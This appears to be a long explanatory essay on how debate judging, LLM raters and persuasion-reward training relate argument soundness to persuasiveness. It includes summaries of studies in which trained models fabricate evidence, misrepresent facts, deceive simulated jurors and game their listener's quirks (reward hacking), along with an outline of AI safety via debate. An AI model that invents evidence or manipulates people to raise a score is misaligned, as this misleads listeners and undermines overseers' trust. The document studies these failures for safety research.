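1. Raters saw no fallacy in about 13% of cases, and those ratings averaged 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. The remaining 87% must therefore have averaged about 0.14 below it, which makes a gap of just over one standard deviation.
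2. Emotional rewriting raised the share of arguments that passed as free of fallacies from about 9% to 14%, or by five in every hundred.
3. If each of those five gained one standard deviation, the average would rise by about 0.05. The actual rise was 0.04.

Missed fallacies could therefore account for the whole increase. The estimate assumes that raters scored these arguments higher because they saw no fault in them. It would be too high if raters overlooked faults because they already liked the arguments. A rise of 0.04 is also small enough to be partly chance.

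Emotion probably also affects convincingness directly. Enjoyment raised convincingness without making readers worse at spotting fallacies, and *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* cites separate work on German arguments in which joy and pride went with higher convincingness and anger with lower. But across whole collections these effects partly cancel out, because emotions that attract some readers put others off. The average gain for faulty arguments is therefore better explained by readers missing the faults, although the evidence comes from one study of short textbook examples.

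A stronger test would add the same emotional wording to sound and unsound arguments. If the wording raises scores directly, both should score higher, but if it works by hiding faults, only the unsound ones should. The difference matters for rater instructions, because telling raters to disregard their feelings might reduce a direct effect but would do little about a fallacy they never noticed.

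## How competitive debate is judged

Raters in most of these experiments read an argument on its own, and nobody pointed out the faults they missed. In competitive debate, the opposing team is expected to point out such faults. Students argue for and against a set proposition, called the motion, and judges apply rules to decide who argued more persuasively. Schools and universities have run such contests for over a century.

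### Format and sides

The largest tournament is the World Universities Debating Championships, or WUDC, held every year in English. It uses the British Parliamentary format, in which two teams of two people argue for the motion and two more teams argue against it. The tournament assigns sides at random and announces them with the motion, 15 minutes before the debate.

*The World Universities Debating Championships Debating and Judging Manual* first appeared for the 2015 championship in Malaysia, because judges had been relying on intuition and local custom. The organisers overhauled it in 2021, and according to WUDC the latest edition is the one for the 2026 championship in Sofia. The basic format has stayed the same. The 2015 edition gave these rules:

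- Teams prepare without coaches, phones or the internet.
- Each speaker has seven minutes, and judges ignore anything a speaker adds after seven and a quarter.
- In the middle five minutes of a speech, opponents may offer interruptions of up to 15 seconds, called points of information. The speaker may refuse some but should accept at least one, and judges can hold it against a speaker who keeps shutting out the same team.
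- The last speaker on each side sums up and may not add new arguments, which opponents would have little chance to answer.

A panel of judges then discusses the debate, ranks the four teams and explains its ranking to them.

### The model judge

Judges are often experienced debaters, but they have to decide as an ordinary voter would. At the World Schools Debating Championships, the equivalent of WUDC for school pupils, judges decide as "the ordinary intelligent voter" which team did most to persuade them "by reasoned argument". WUDC uses the same imaginary voter, who follows the news, has no specialist knowledge or fixed view of the motion, and isn't taken in by fallacies. In its *Official Judge's Handbook* for 2027, written for an American school debate series, the Reagan Foundation asks judges to think like the average American voter and warns debaters that they may lose points for heavy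 jargon.

Debate judges apply a standard that falls between Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's two senses of a strong argument. They estimate what would persuade an audience, but they imagine an audience that reasons better than most.

Debate judges still give credit for delivery. World Schools judges give 40% of the marks for content, 40% for style and 20% for strategy. WUDC sets no fixed percentages, and its judges weigh the reasons and the delivery together. The 2015 WUDC manual did tell judges to consider whether an argument had been "logically persuasive". It also distinguished rules from advice. It advised speakers to label their points clearly, but a judge could not mark a team down just for failing to do so. The language model judges that preferred an answer because it had headings and bullet points would have broken that rule.

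Judges must also set aside their own opinions. Schut (2007) explains in *Judges' Guideline* that a judge who opposes the death penalty can't make the team defending it lose for that reason. A similar instruction had little effect on the language model judges that Zahraei and colleagues tested.

WSDC judges may use general knowledge but not specialist knowledge, and they may not complete an argument that a speaker left half explained. The National Speech & Debate Association, the main American organisation for school debating, tells judges in a briefing, "Do not step in / read into the debate". If judges could refute arguments themselves, teams would be debating the panel as well as each other, and the result would depend on what the panel happened to know. So a plausible falsehood stands unless an opponent challenges it, even if a judge knows it is false.

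There are exceptions. Schut lets a judge mark down a team that contradicts itself, whether or not the opponents notice, and WUDC judges can disregard a claim that plainly conflicts with common knowledge. In Canada, teams may sometimes bring a case they prepared in advance, which tempts them to pick a subject that nobody else knows. The *Canadian Parliamentary Debate Unified Ruleset and Debating and Judging Manual* (2025) therefore includes a "specialised knowledge call", an objection that a case requires more knowledge than an ordinary informed person has.

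### Evidence rules in American debate

In British Parliamentary debates, speakers rely on what they remember, and nobody looks up their facts. In American policy debate, teams research one topic for a whole season, read out quoted passages from their sources, and can demand to see the passages that opponents quote. The National Debate Tournament (2026), the championship for American college teams, expects participants to follow the American Forensics Association's code of ethics, which forbids fabricating or distorting evidence.

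High school teams follow a manual that the National Speech & Debate Association last updated in September 2025. Its evidence rules cover policy debate and Public Forum, a shorter format meant for listeners without debating experience. Debaters must be able to produce their sources, and they can lose the round for inventing or distorting one, however well they argued otherwise.

These rules establish that a source exists and supports the quotation, but not that the source is right. Policy debate also favors teams that make many arguments. Many debaters speak at over 300 words a minute to fit more in, and judges commonly treat an unanswered argument as conceded. In the college format, one six-minute speech has to answer 15 minutes of opposing argument, so a team can win on a weak point that its opponents had no time to reach. This tactic is less effective in parliamentary debate, where speakers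 talk at closer to normal speed and judges ask how much each point matters.

### Argument B with and without a good opponent

Suppose a team proposes that schools should ban phones and relies on Argument B, in which Northfield's marks soared after a ban. Its opponents reply only that pupils need to reach their parents in an emergency, and don't question whether the ban caused the rise. The judge can still find the evidence thin, because it comes from one school and the World Schools briefing requires the proposing side to show that its motion holds in most circumstances. But a judge who suspects that the exam was easier that year should not let that affect the decision. Argument B would probably earn some credit, and could win if the reply was weak enough.

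A competent opponent can challenge the causal claim with one point of information, asking whether marks also rose at schools that still allowed phones. The speaker has no answer, because nobody made the comparison. A later speaker can add that the line about parents who care insults the other side without answering it. The judge may now discount the causal claim, because a debater made the objection. Argument B's score can therefore fall even though its wording is the same, and a rating that leaves out the reply would miss this change.

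Opponents are much less able to expose a false premise. A parliamentary team with 15 minutes and no internet would have no way to find out if Northfield's marks had never risen, or if the trial in Argument A had never taken place. In Public Forum, opponents could ask for the source, and the team might lose the round for inventing the claim. But a genuine newspaper report about Northfield would satisfy the evidence rules, and opponents would again have to point out the faulty inference themselves. The two traditions protect different parts of soundness, and both rely on opponents to challenge the argument.

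### What debating does to debaters' beliefs

Because tournaments assign sides at random, researchers can test whether arguing for a position makes people believe it. For *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four British Parliamentary tournaments, two in person and two online. Across 19 motions, the debaters answered questions after preparing their speeches and again after the debate, before they knew the result. Any consistent difference between the two sides' answers just before the debate must come from the side they were assigned.

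The surveys measured three things:

- Debaters estimated the probability that a factual statement was true, where the truth would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that over 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area, Europe's zone of border-free travel.
- They estimated the chance that their side would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. This measures confidence in the case and leaves out confidence in their own speaking.
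- They divided money between a neutral charity and one linked to the motion.

The researchers used the formula behind the Brier score to reward accurate estimates. A debater who gave a statement a 70% probability had a 91% chance of winning the prize if the statement was true and a 51% chance if it was false.

Before the debate began, debaters thought that facts favoring their side were more likely to be true and that their side had the stronger case. Each effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The charity measure showed only weak signs of a shift. Across the measures, the effects averaged about a fifth of those in laboratory studies. Those studies may have used more divisive subjects or been published because their results were large.

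After hearing the other side for an hour, debaters counted more arguments for their opponents than before, but the gap in beliefs between the two sides stayed about the same. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference either. More experienced and more successful debaters shifted their factual beliefs less, but they became just as overconfident in their side's case. Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the effect to preparation, when debaters look harder for arguments on their own side and then don't allow for having done so.

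Judges also gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side. This fits the theory that people convince themselves in order to convince others. But someone who already knows good arguments for a position is likely both to believe it and to speak well for it, so conviction may not have caused the higher scores. In either case, people who write arguments to win a score can become worse at judging which side has the better evidence.

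### Audience votes and Project Debater

IBM used a different kind of score for its Project Debater system. In San Francisco in February 2019, the system argued that governments should subsidise preschools. Its opponent was Harish Natarajan, a champion debater who had contributed to the 2015 WUDC manual. The audience voted before and after, and the winner was whoever had moved more votes:

| | Before | After |
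|---|---|---|
| For subsidies | 79% | 62% |
| Against subsidies | 13% | 30% |

Natarajan won by 17 points. How many points each side could gain depended on the audience's starting views, so Project Debater could have gained at most 21 points, while Natarajan could have gained 87. It is also unclear from the shift why people changed their votes. They may have heard a good objection or liked a human speaker more than a synthetic voice.

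IBM also asked the audience which side had better enriched their knowledge, and 58% chose Project Debater while 20% chose Natarajan. The same audience therefore produced opposite winners depending on the question, which a single score for the debate would have hidden. The knowledge question doesn't measure soundness, though, since people can feel informed by something false.

### Language models as debate judges

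To evaluate Project Debater, IBM had also asked crowd workers to rate written opening speeches. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models rate 631 of these speeches. The speeches averaged about 600 words, far longer than the arguments in most quality collections. Expert human debaters had delivered 152 of them, and Project Debater and five other automatic methods had produced the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech in support of the topic, and the models got the same instructions.

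Several of the larger models agreed with an individual human rater about as well as two human raters agreed with each other. The strong judges also ranked the sources of speeches much as people did, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 between the judges' average scores and people's, but they were harsher. Qwen-2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4, as people did, but gave those by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings.

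That harshness may count in the models' favour. GPT-2 wrote text that flows fairly well but argues badly, and the crowd rated it generously. The gap between the models' scores and the crowd's was smaller for speeches that a program had assembled from human-written arguments, which tend to have better reasons but worse flow. This pattern would appear if the models gave more weight to reasons than the crowd did, but also if they simply penalised the oddities of old machine-written text. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because its single score combines style, relevance, factual accuracy and strength of argument.

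Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and all five judges they used preferred these to the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches. The human speeches were transcripts of spoken delivery, while GPT-4.1's came in tidy paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary, so the comparison favoured GPT-4.1 on presentation. Every speech in the study was an opening speech, so the judges never had to decide whether someone had answered an objection, which is the part of a debate that most exposes bad reasoning.

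### Debate verdicts as rewards

A language model rewarded for winning debates on randomly assigned sides would learn to argue well for whichever side it got, because the reward would not favour the true side. Tournament organisers also choose motions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so a win is weak evidence for the winning side's position and better evidence of the speakers' skill.

Debaters can fairly reply that judged debate exists to train advocates, so a student who wins with the weaker case has done what the exercise asks. Tournaments are not set up to find the truth, so it makes little sense to fault them for failing to do so. For the same reason, we can learn little from their results about proposals to have two AI models debate in front of a judge who wants the correct answer. This difference in purpose is also a reason not to use tournament verdicts unchanged when the goal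 is to reward soundness.

Tournaments keep persuasion tied to reasons by letting an opponent question the speaker, requiring judges to justify their decisions, and penalizing invented evidence. These safeguards may be worth borrowing. A reward model that reads one argument and returns a number has none of them, so, like the judge who heard Argument B go unchallenged, it scores an argument that no one has questioned.

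Penalties may also deter a model less than they deter a student. Suppose an invented statistic raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 60% if nobody catches it, but loses the team the round if somebody does. A debater who cares only about the round gains by cheating unless opponents catch it at least one time in six. A student also risks a reputation and a place on the team, while a model in training loses only the reward for that round unless its developers add a further penalty.

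## Training argument generators on persuasiveness rewards

Most systems that train a language model to persuade have it address a single listener, with no opponent, and reward it based on how much the listener's view changes.

### How the training loop works

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the generator) writes several arguments on a topic. A scorer grades them, and training adjusts the generator to favour the high-scoring ones. The scorer can be a reward model or a simulated listener, a second language model that rates its agreement with the claim before and after reading the argument.

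Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training procedure, compares each argument with others written for the same topic. If four arguments move a simulated listener by 10, 20, 30 and 60 points, the average is 30. GRPO makes the 60-point argument more likely and the 10-point and 20-point ones less likely, and leaves the 30-point one roughly as it was. A false premise lowers an argument's reward only if the scorer detects it.

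Developers can also use a scorer without changing the generator. In best-of-*n* selection, the generator writes *n* candidates and the scorer picks one, so it can only pick from what the generator already writes. If one in a thousand of the generator's arguments cites a made-up trial, a scorer that chooses among 12 candidates will pick such an argument at most about 12 times in a thousand. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each round builds on the last and a rare trick can become common. Between these two methods, some developers collect the winning arguments and train the generator to imitate them.

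### When a higher score lowers soundness

A simple model shows when choosing by score makes arguments less sound. Let the score be *r* = *s* + *p*, where *s* is the part that comes from soundness and *p* is everything else the scorer likes, such as length, warmth or confidence. Suppose that among the arguments a generator writes on one topic, *s* and *p* are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of the two. Write σ*s* and σ*p* for their standard deviations and ρ for their correlation. The average soundness of arguments with score *r* is then

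E[*s* | *r*] = mean of *s* + *b* × (*r* − mean of *r*), where *b* = (σ*s*² + ρσ*s*σ*p*) / (σ*s*² + σ*p*² + 2ρσ*s*σ*p*).

The denominator is the variance of the score, so it is positive. Choosing higher scores therefore lowers soundness only if the numerator is negative, which means

ρ < −σ*s* / σ*p*.

A correlation can't go below −1, so choosing by score can make arguments less sound on average only when their other appeal varies more than their soundness does. If the two are unrelated, choosing by score makes arguments sounder on average, even when the scorer responds mostly to the other appeal.

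If σ*s* is 1 and σ*p* is 2, the threshold is −0.5. The best of 12 candidates scores about 1.63 standard deviations above the average on *r*, and the best of 20 about 1.87. The table shows how much the chosen argument differs from an average one.

| Correlation of soundness with other appeal | Soundness, best of 12 | Soundness, best of 20 | Total score, best of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.73 | +0.84 | +3.64 |
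| −0.25 | +0.41 | +0.47 | +3.26 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | +2.82 |
| −0.8 | −0.73 | −0.84 | +2.19 |

A wider choice enlarges the effect, whether positive or negative. The total score rises in every row, so a developer who watches only the score can't tell whether soundness is improving.

The same threshold holds for reinforcement learning if the procedure penalises the generator for drifting from its starting point and its arguments still follow the bell curves. Ideal training then shifts average soundness by an amount proportional to σ*s*² + ρσ*s*σ*p*, the numerator of *b*. In practice, training can also lead a generator to write arguments unlike any it wrote at first, and we can infer little about those from the original correlation.

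The threshold applies only if the scorer can detect soundness. If the scorer has only the text and can't tell a real trial from an invented one, a premise's truth adds nothing to the score, and any negative correlation between truth and appeal is enough to do harm.

The relevant correlation between cogency and effectiveness is the one across a single generator's attempts at a single topic. Experts working with Wachsmuth and colleagues gave closely related scores for the two, but they were rating posts by many writers, some careful and some careless. Two conditions can lower the correlation when the writer stays the same.

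One cause of the trade-off between evidence and other appeals is limited space. Suppose an argument has 100 words, each word of evidence adds *a* to the score and each word of other appeal adds *c*. Every word used for one is unavailable for the other, so the correlation between the two word counts is exactly −1, and choosing by score reduces the evidence whenever *c* is greater than *a*. Describing the trial takes up most of Argument A's words, leaving no room for the worried parent.

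Persuasiveness and soundness also diverge when evidence is weak. If a town has run a trial in twelve schools, describing the trial makes an argument both sounder and more convincing. Without such a trial, an honest writer soon runs out of things to add, and the remaining ways to raise the score, such as dropping "probably" or inventing a trial, make the argument worse.

### A reward model that chose replies in political conversations

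Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test of a persuasion reward on people. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

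The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions:

- present plenty of facts and evidence;
- tell stories;
- show that other people agree;
- appeal to the listener's moral values;
- draw out the listener's views before arguing;
- use techniques from debates in the British Parliament;
- choose freely among all of these;
- simply be as persuasive as possible.

Models told to present facts moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, more than models given any other instruction. Those told only to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points.

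The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, it picked the most promising of 12 candidate replies in the second experiment and of 20 in the third. This is best-of-*n* selection, so the generators did not change. The two open-weight generators, versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, became 2.32 points more persuasive. The smaller one rose from about 6 points to 9, matching GPT-4o as released in August 2024. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less and gave the reward model less to choose from.

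The researchers also extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate their accuracy. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. The table compares four changes to a model. The last row compares an instruction to use fabricated information with the ordinary instruction to present facts.

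| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the reply (Llama 3.1) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Generator imitates successful conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 replaces that of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to fabricate (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The first and third rows fit the worry that persuasion comes at the expense of truth. The last row does not, because the model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, making more inaccurate claims was not associated with more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of supplying a lot of information, which did persuade people. Each additional claim was associated with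 about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the reward model raised the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. A model that makes more claims seems to resort to less certain ones and get more of them wrong.

The fabrication test was weak, however. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two versions of the model produced nearly the same number of falsehoods, and listeners had little difference to react to. Blatant lies might be much more or much less persuasive.

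Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at the conversations they expected to be most persuasive, whatever the combination of model, instruction and training. These contained 22.1 claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives roughly six or seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also about fifteen accurate ones instead of five. Someone who wanted to learn about the issue might prefer the longer list even with its errors. The fact-checking did not measure whether the claims supported the conclusion, and a model could recite fifteen correct facts about schools without giving a good reason to ban phones.

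Models have since become strong persuaders by human standards too. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg's team, reported that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A human opponent is therefore a less reliable check on a persuasive model than one debater is on another.

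### Invented evidence at the Old Bailey

Training a generator can change its output much more than choosing among its replies can. An early warning came from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards a model for answers that people approve of. When people had a few minutes to check each answer, training made the models better at convincing them but not at answering correctly. The study used models that are now old, and it tested them on reading questions and programming, not arguments about policy.

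*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,221 criminal cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case has a fixed list of evidence. The generator plays the prosecutor and sees the whole list, while a simulated juror, the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, sees only what the prosecutor presents. Fabrication is easy to spot because anything the prosecutor cites that isn't on the list counts as fabricated.

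The prosecutor speaks three times, and after each speech the juror states a probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The reward is

(probability of guilt after the third speech) − (starting probability) + 0.1 × (score for correct format).

The reward doesn't depend on whether the defendant was guilty or the evidence was real. The two generators, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, are small models trained for 100 steps on 1,121 of the cases and tested on the other 100.

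Training made both models more persuasive. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised the stubborn juror's probability of guilt by 0.49 on average and Qwen3-8B by 0.37. Afterwards, both raised it by 0.86, to about 0.96. But the number of fabricated claims per case also rose, from about one to more than six, even though the instructions told the prosecutor to be honest. In one theft case, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a pub, though the trial was held no later than 1913.

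The generator fabricated something in 73% of cases after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all cases after training against the stubborn one. The simple model predicts this increase when evidence is weak for the task. The stubborn juror demanded overwhelming proof, but the generator had no more real evidence than it had with the neutral juror, so fabrication was the easiest way to meet the demand.

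To see what the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues used another copy of the juror model to label each prosecution with any of 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which they classed as misaligned. They analysed 8,800 prosecutions and subtracted the average effect of each case and of each combination of generator and instructions, so that an easy case would not make a strategy look effective. Three misaligned strategies were among those that went most strongly with conviction:

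- Misrepresentation distorts a real piece of evidence, for example by turning a man "of similar build" into a positive identification.
- Belief coercion tells the juror what to conclude, for example that the evidence pushes the probability of guilt "to over 90%".
- False information adds facts that the evidence doesn't contain.

Some legitimate strategies, including appeals to logic, also correlated with the juror convicting. Training rewarded both legitimate and illegitimate strategies, so it drifted towards whichever was easier to find. These correlations are within the generators' own output and can't prove that any single strategy caused the juror to convict.

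The list of legitimate strategies is also generous, since it includes time pressure, flattery and telling people what they already believe. A prosecutor could avoid all 11 misaligned strategies and still argue badly, so a fall in their use doesn't necessarily mean the arguments are sounder.

The design probably exaggerates how well fabrication works. The juror's instructions stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, which no real juror could assume. There was also no defence advocate, and one who could ask to see the surveillance video would have quickly ended that line of argument. The result therefore applies best to training set-ups where the listener trusts the speaker and can't check the claims.

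The trained generators also made more false claims outside the courtroom. The increase was substantial on both of the other tasks the researchers tested, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice, though the generators had not trained on either.

### Deception and error

Wei and colleagues call invented evidence deception if the generator can tell that the claim has no support and presents it anyway, and hallucination if it can't tell. To distinguish the two, they collected claims that the generators had fabricated before, midway through and after training, and asked each generator whether each claim was a true fact about the case. They asked once as a plain question about the evidence and once in the middle of the trial, with the generator still in the prosecutor's role.

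Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise as false than earlier ones. But late-stage generators were worse than early ones at recognising the same fabrications, and both did worse in role than when questioned plainly. Some fabrications were deception by this definition, because the generator could identify them as false when asked, and others were hallucination.

The test is limited because a generator that correctly labels a claim as false when asked may not have represented it as false while writing. The distinction doesn't matter to the listener, but it affects the remedy. A generator that can't tell true claims from false ones needs better knowledge, while one that can tell needs a different incentive. Wei and colleagues tried both approaches, and training the generators to detect fabrications barely reduced their use of misaligned strategies.

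### Simulated customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether the same thing happens in competitive settings. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different personalities, who each read two messages and chose one. One method then trained each model to imitate the winning messages. A second method also trained it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave for their choices.

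The table shows results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o, a separate model, checked every message against the product description, biography or article it was based on, and flagged misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in the other messages.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
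|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| News posts, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| News posts, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The flagged share rose in five of the six rows. One trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product page didn't give the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. The 188.6% rise in disinformation that the paper reports in the fifth row was from under 2% of posts to under 5%.

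The gains and harms are less closely linked than the paper's summary suggests, partly because the summary pairs gains from one model or method with harms from another. In the sales task, Llama gained nearly 6 points while misrepresentation rose by about three pitches in a thousand. Qwen gained almost nothing, and its misrepresentation rose by slightly more. If competition were driving the falsehoods, Qwen's misrepresentation should have risen less than Llama's. Some of the change may come simply from retraining a model on a small set of texts, and a control trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much.

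Llama's news posts, by contrast, became both more popular and more accurate. In terms of the simple model, the more appealing posts may have tended to be more accurate for Llama and less accurate for Qwen, although the experiment did not measure this. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but that instruction alone did not prevent the increases.

The simulated audience's preferences were close to those of real people in the one task where the researchers checked. People chose the trained Llama's pitch over the untrained Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

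### Persuasion without lying

In Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow described in 2011, a sender persuades a receiver without making false statements. The sender decides what information the receiver will see, and the receiver draws the correct inferences from it. In their example, 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. If the prosecutor arranges an investigation that reveals everything, the judge convicts 30. The prosecutor can instead arrange one that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how this investigation works, but anyone it implicates is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

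Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to design a training reward. A small generator, Llama-3.2-3B, argued for claims taken from debate websites and similar sources. A larger Llama model played the receiver and chose one of seven positions, from strong opposition to strong support. The reward was how far the receiver's position rose from its starting point. After training, the average gain over three rounds of conversation increased from 0.21 to 0.38 of a step on this scale. The trained generator was also more persuasive with two receivers not used in training, though only slightly so with one of them.

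Cheng and You report that training taught the generator to include more information and to calibrate its claims better. This would be an encouraging contrast with the Old Bailey result, but they illustrate it with examples and report no count of true and false claims. Their reward has the same form as the Old Bailey one, since both reward moving a simulated listener. The theory assumes that a sender commits to an honest signal, but nothing in the reward enforces that commitment. On open-ended topics without a fixed list of evidence, added information is hard to tell from invented information, so the contrast may come from what the researchers measured.

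*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) also trained a generator on a persuasion reward. The generator listed likely objections before each reply, and a separate predictor estimated how strongly the listener held each one. The reward was the share of the remaining distance to full agreement that the listener moved. Moving a listener from 0.4 to 0.7 agreement covers half of the remaining 0.6 and gives a reward of 0.5, as does moving one from 0.7 to 0.85. Anticipating objections is part of reasonableness in the scheme of Wachsmuth and colleagues, so the persuasion reward here encouraged an element of good argument. But the reward depended only on agreement, so it did not measure whether the replies to those objections were true.

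The results of Han and colleagues also show that a generator can learn the quirks of its listener. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the list of objections, raised one small generator's effect on the listener it trained with from 8.4 to 14.7 points but lowered its effect on a different listener, Phi-4, from 21.5 to 16.2. A second generator improved on all three listeners in the study. Part of a gain measured only on the training listener may therefore be reward hacking, which would not carry over to people.

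### Which stage of training adds persuasiveness

Studies disagree about whether imitation is enough to make a generator persuasive. Hackenburg et al. and Han et al. found that imitating successful conversations added almost nothing to persuasiveness, while selecting or training on a persuasion score added a good deal. Dalmiere, Marchand et al. (2026) found the reverse in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*.

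They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests, and trained it in three stages. In the first, it imitated conspiracy websites, which removed its remaining reluctance to write persuasive text. In the second, it imitated persuasive arguments. In the third, it learned from pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had moved readers clearly more than the other. This method, identity preference optimisation, makes the winning argument more likely relative to the losing one without a separate reward model. The researchers then randomly assigned 835 people in the United States to read texts on ten political issues from one of the stages, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source, and measured how far their opinions moved:

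| Source of the texts | Average change of opinion |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Model after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Same model after imitating persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| Same model after preference training | 0.185 |

Imitation produced a clear gain of 0.30 standard deviations, and preference training added 0.03, which was not significant. Dalmiere and colleagues point out that this doesn't show preference training has no effect. It also used the same arguments as the previous stage, so the model had little new to learn from it.

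The starting points probably explain much of the disagreement. A model trained on conspiracy websites can learn a lot from any collection of decent arguments, while the generators in the other two studies could already hold a conversation. The GPT-4 result also differs from earlier work. Hackenburg and colleagues found that even a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points out of 100, but in this study GPT-4 did no better than neutral text. This study's analysis was not registered in advance, and it measured only opinion change, so an argument that moved a reader by repeating a conspiracy theory counted as much as one that did so with evidence.

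## Whether debate helps judges tell sound from persuasive

A model can persuade a lone listener with an invented trial because nobody is there to object. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second model that is rewarded for objecting. Both models see a question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Unlike students at a debate tournament, the models choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

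The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a liar should expect to lose, and each model does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. The judge would still reward persuasiveness, but the truth would be easiest to argue persuasively.

### Why a short debate could be enough

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds better. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that both sides thought decisive, not a full list of each place's merits.

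Debate can save a judge a lot of work. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't count them all, but can ask Alice how many are below 500 and how many are above. Her answers must add up to 170, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half the same way. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

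In complexity theory, a judge who can only make quick checks can verify answers to problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that mathematicians believe is much larger than NP and that includes perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since neither people nor language models play perfectly.

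"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest program and a lying program took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if the liar could change its answer.

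The argument needs several things to be true:

- The honest debater can find the fault in the other side's argument.
- The judge recognises the fault once the debaters have narrowed the dispute to it, even if it supports something the judge already believes.
- The judge can trust the evidence. The debaters couldn't fake a pixel, but a debater can misquote a study.
- The judge treats one exposed falsehood as decisive, and doesn't let a moving point elsewhere make up for it.

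Irving and colleagues were unsure whether the second condition holds, because people tend to judge arguments by whether they like the conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a related suggestion that debate helps only judges with some minimum level of ability. The fourth condition depends on what judges are told to do, and not every study has kept it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) dropped the rule that judges must vote against a debater caught lying.

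### Arguments whose fault nobody can find

The first condition fails for obfuscated arguments, a term Barnes and Christiano use in *Debate update*. They ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that had to contain an error, but neither side knew where.

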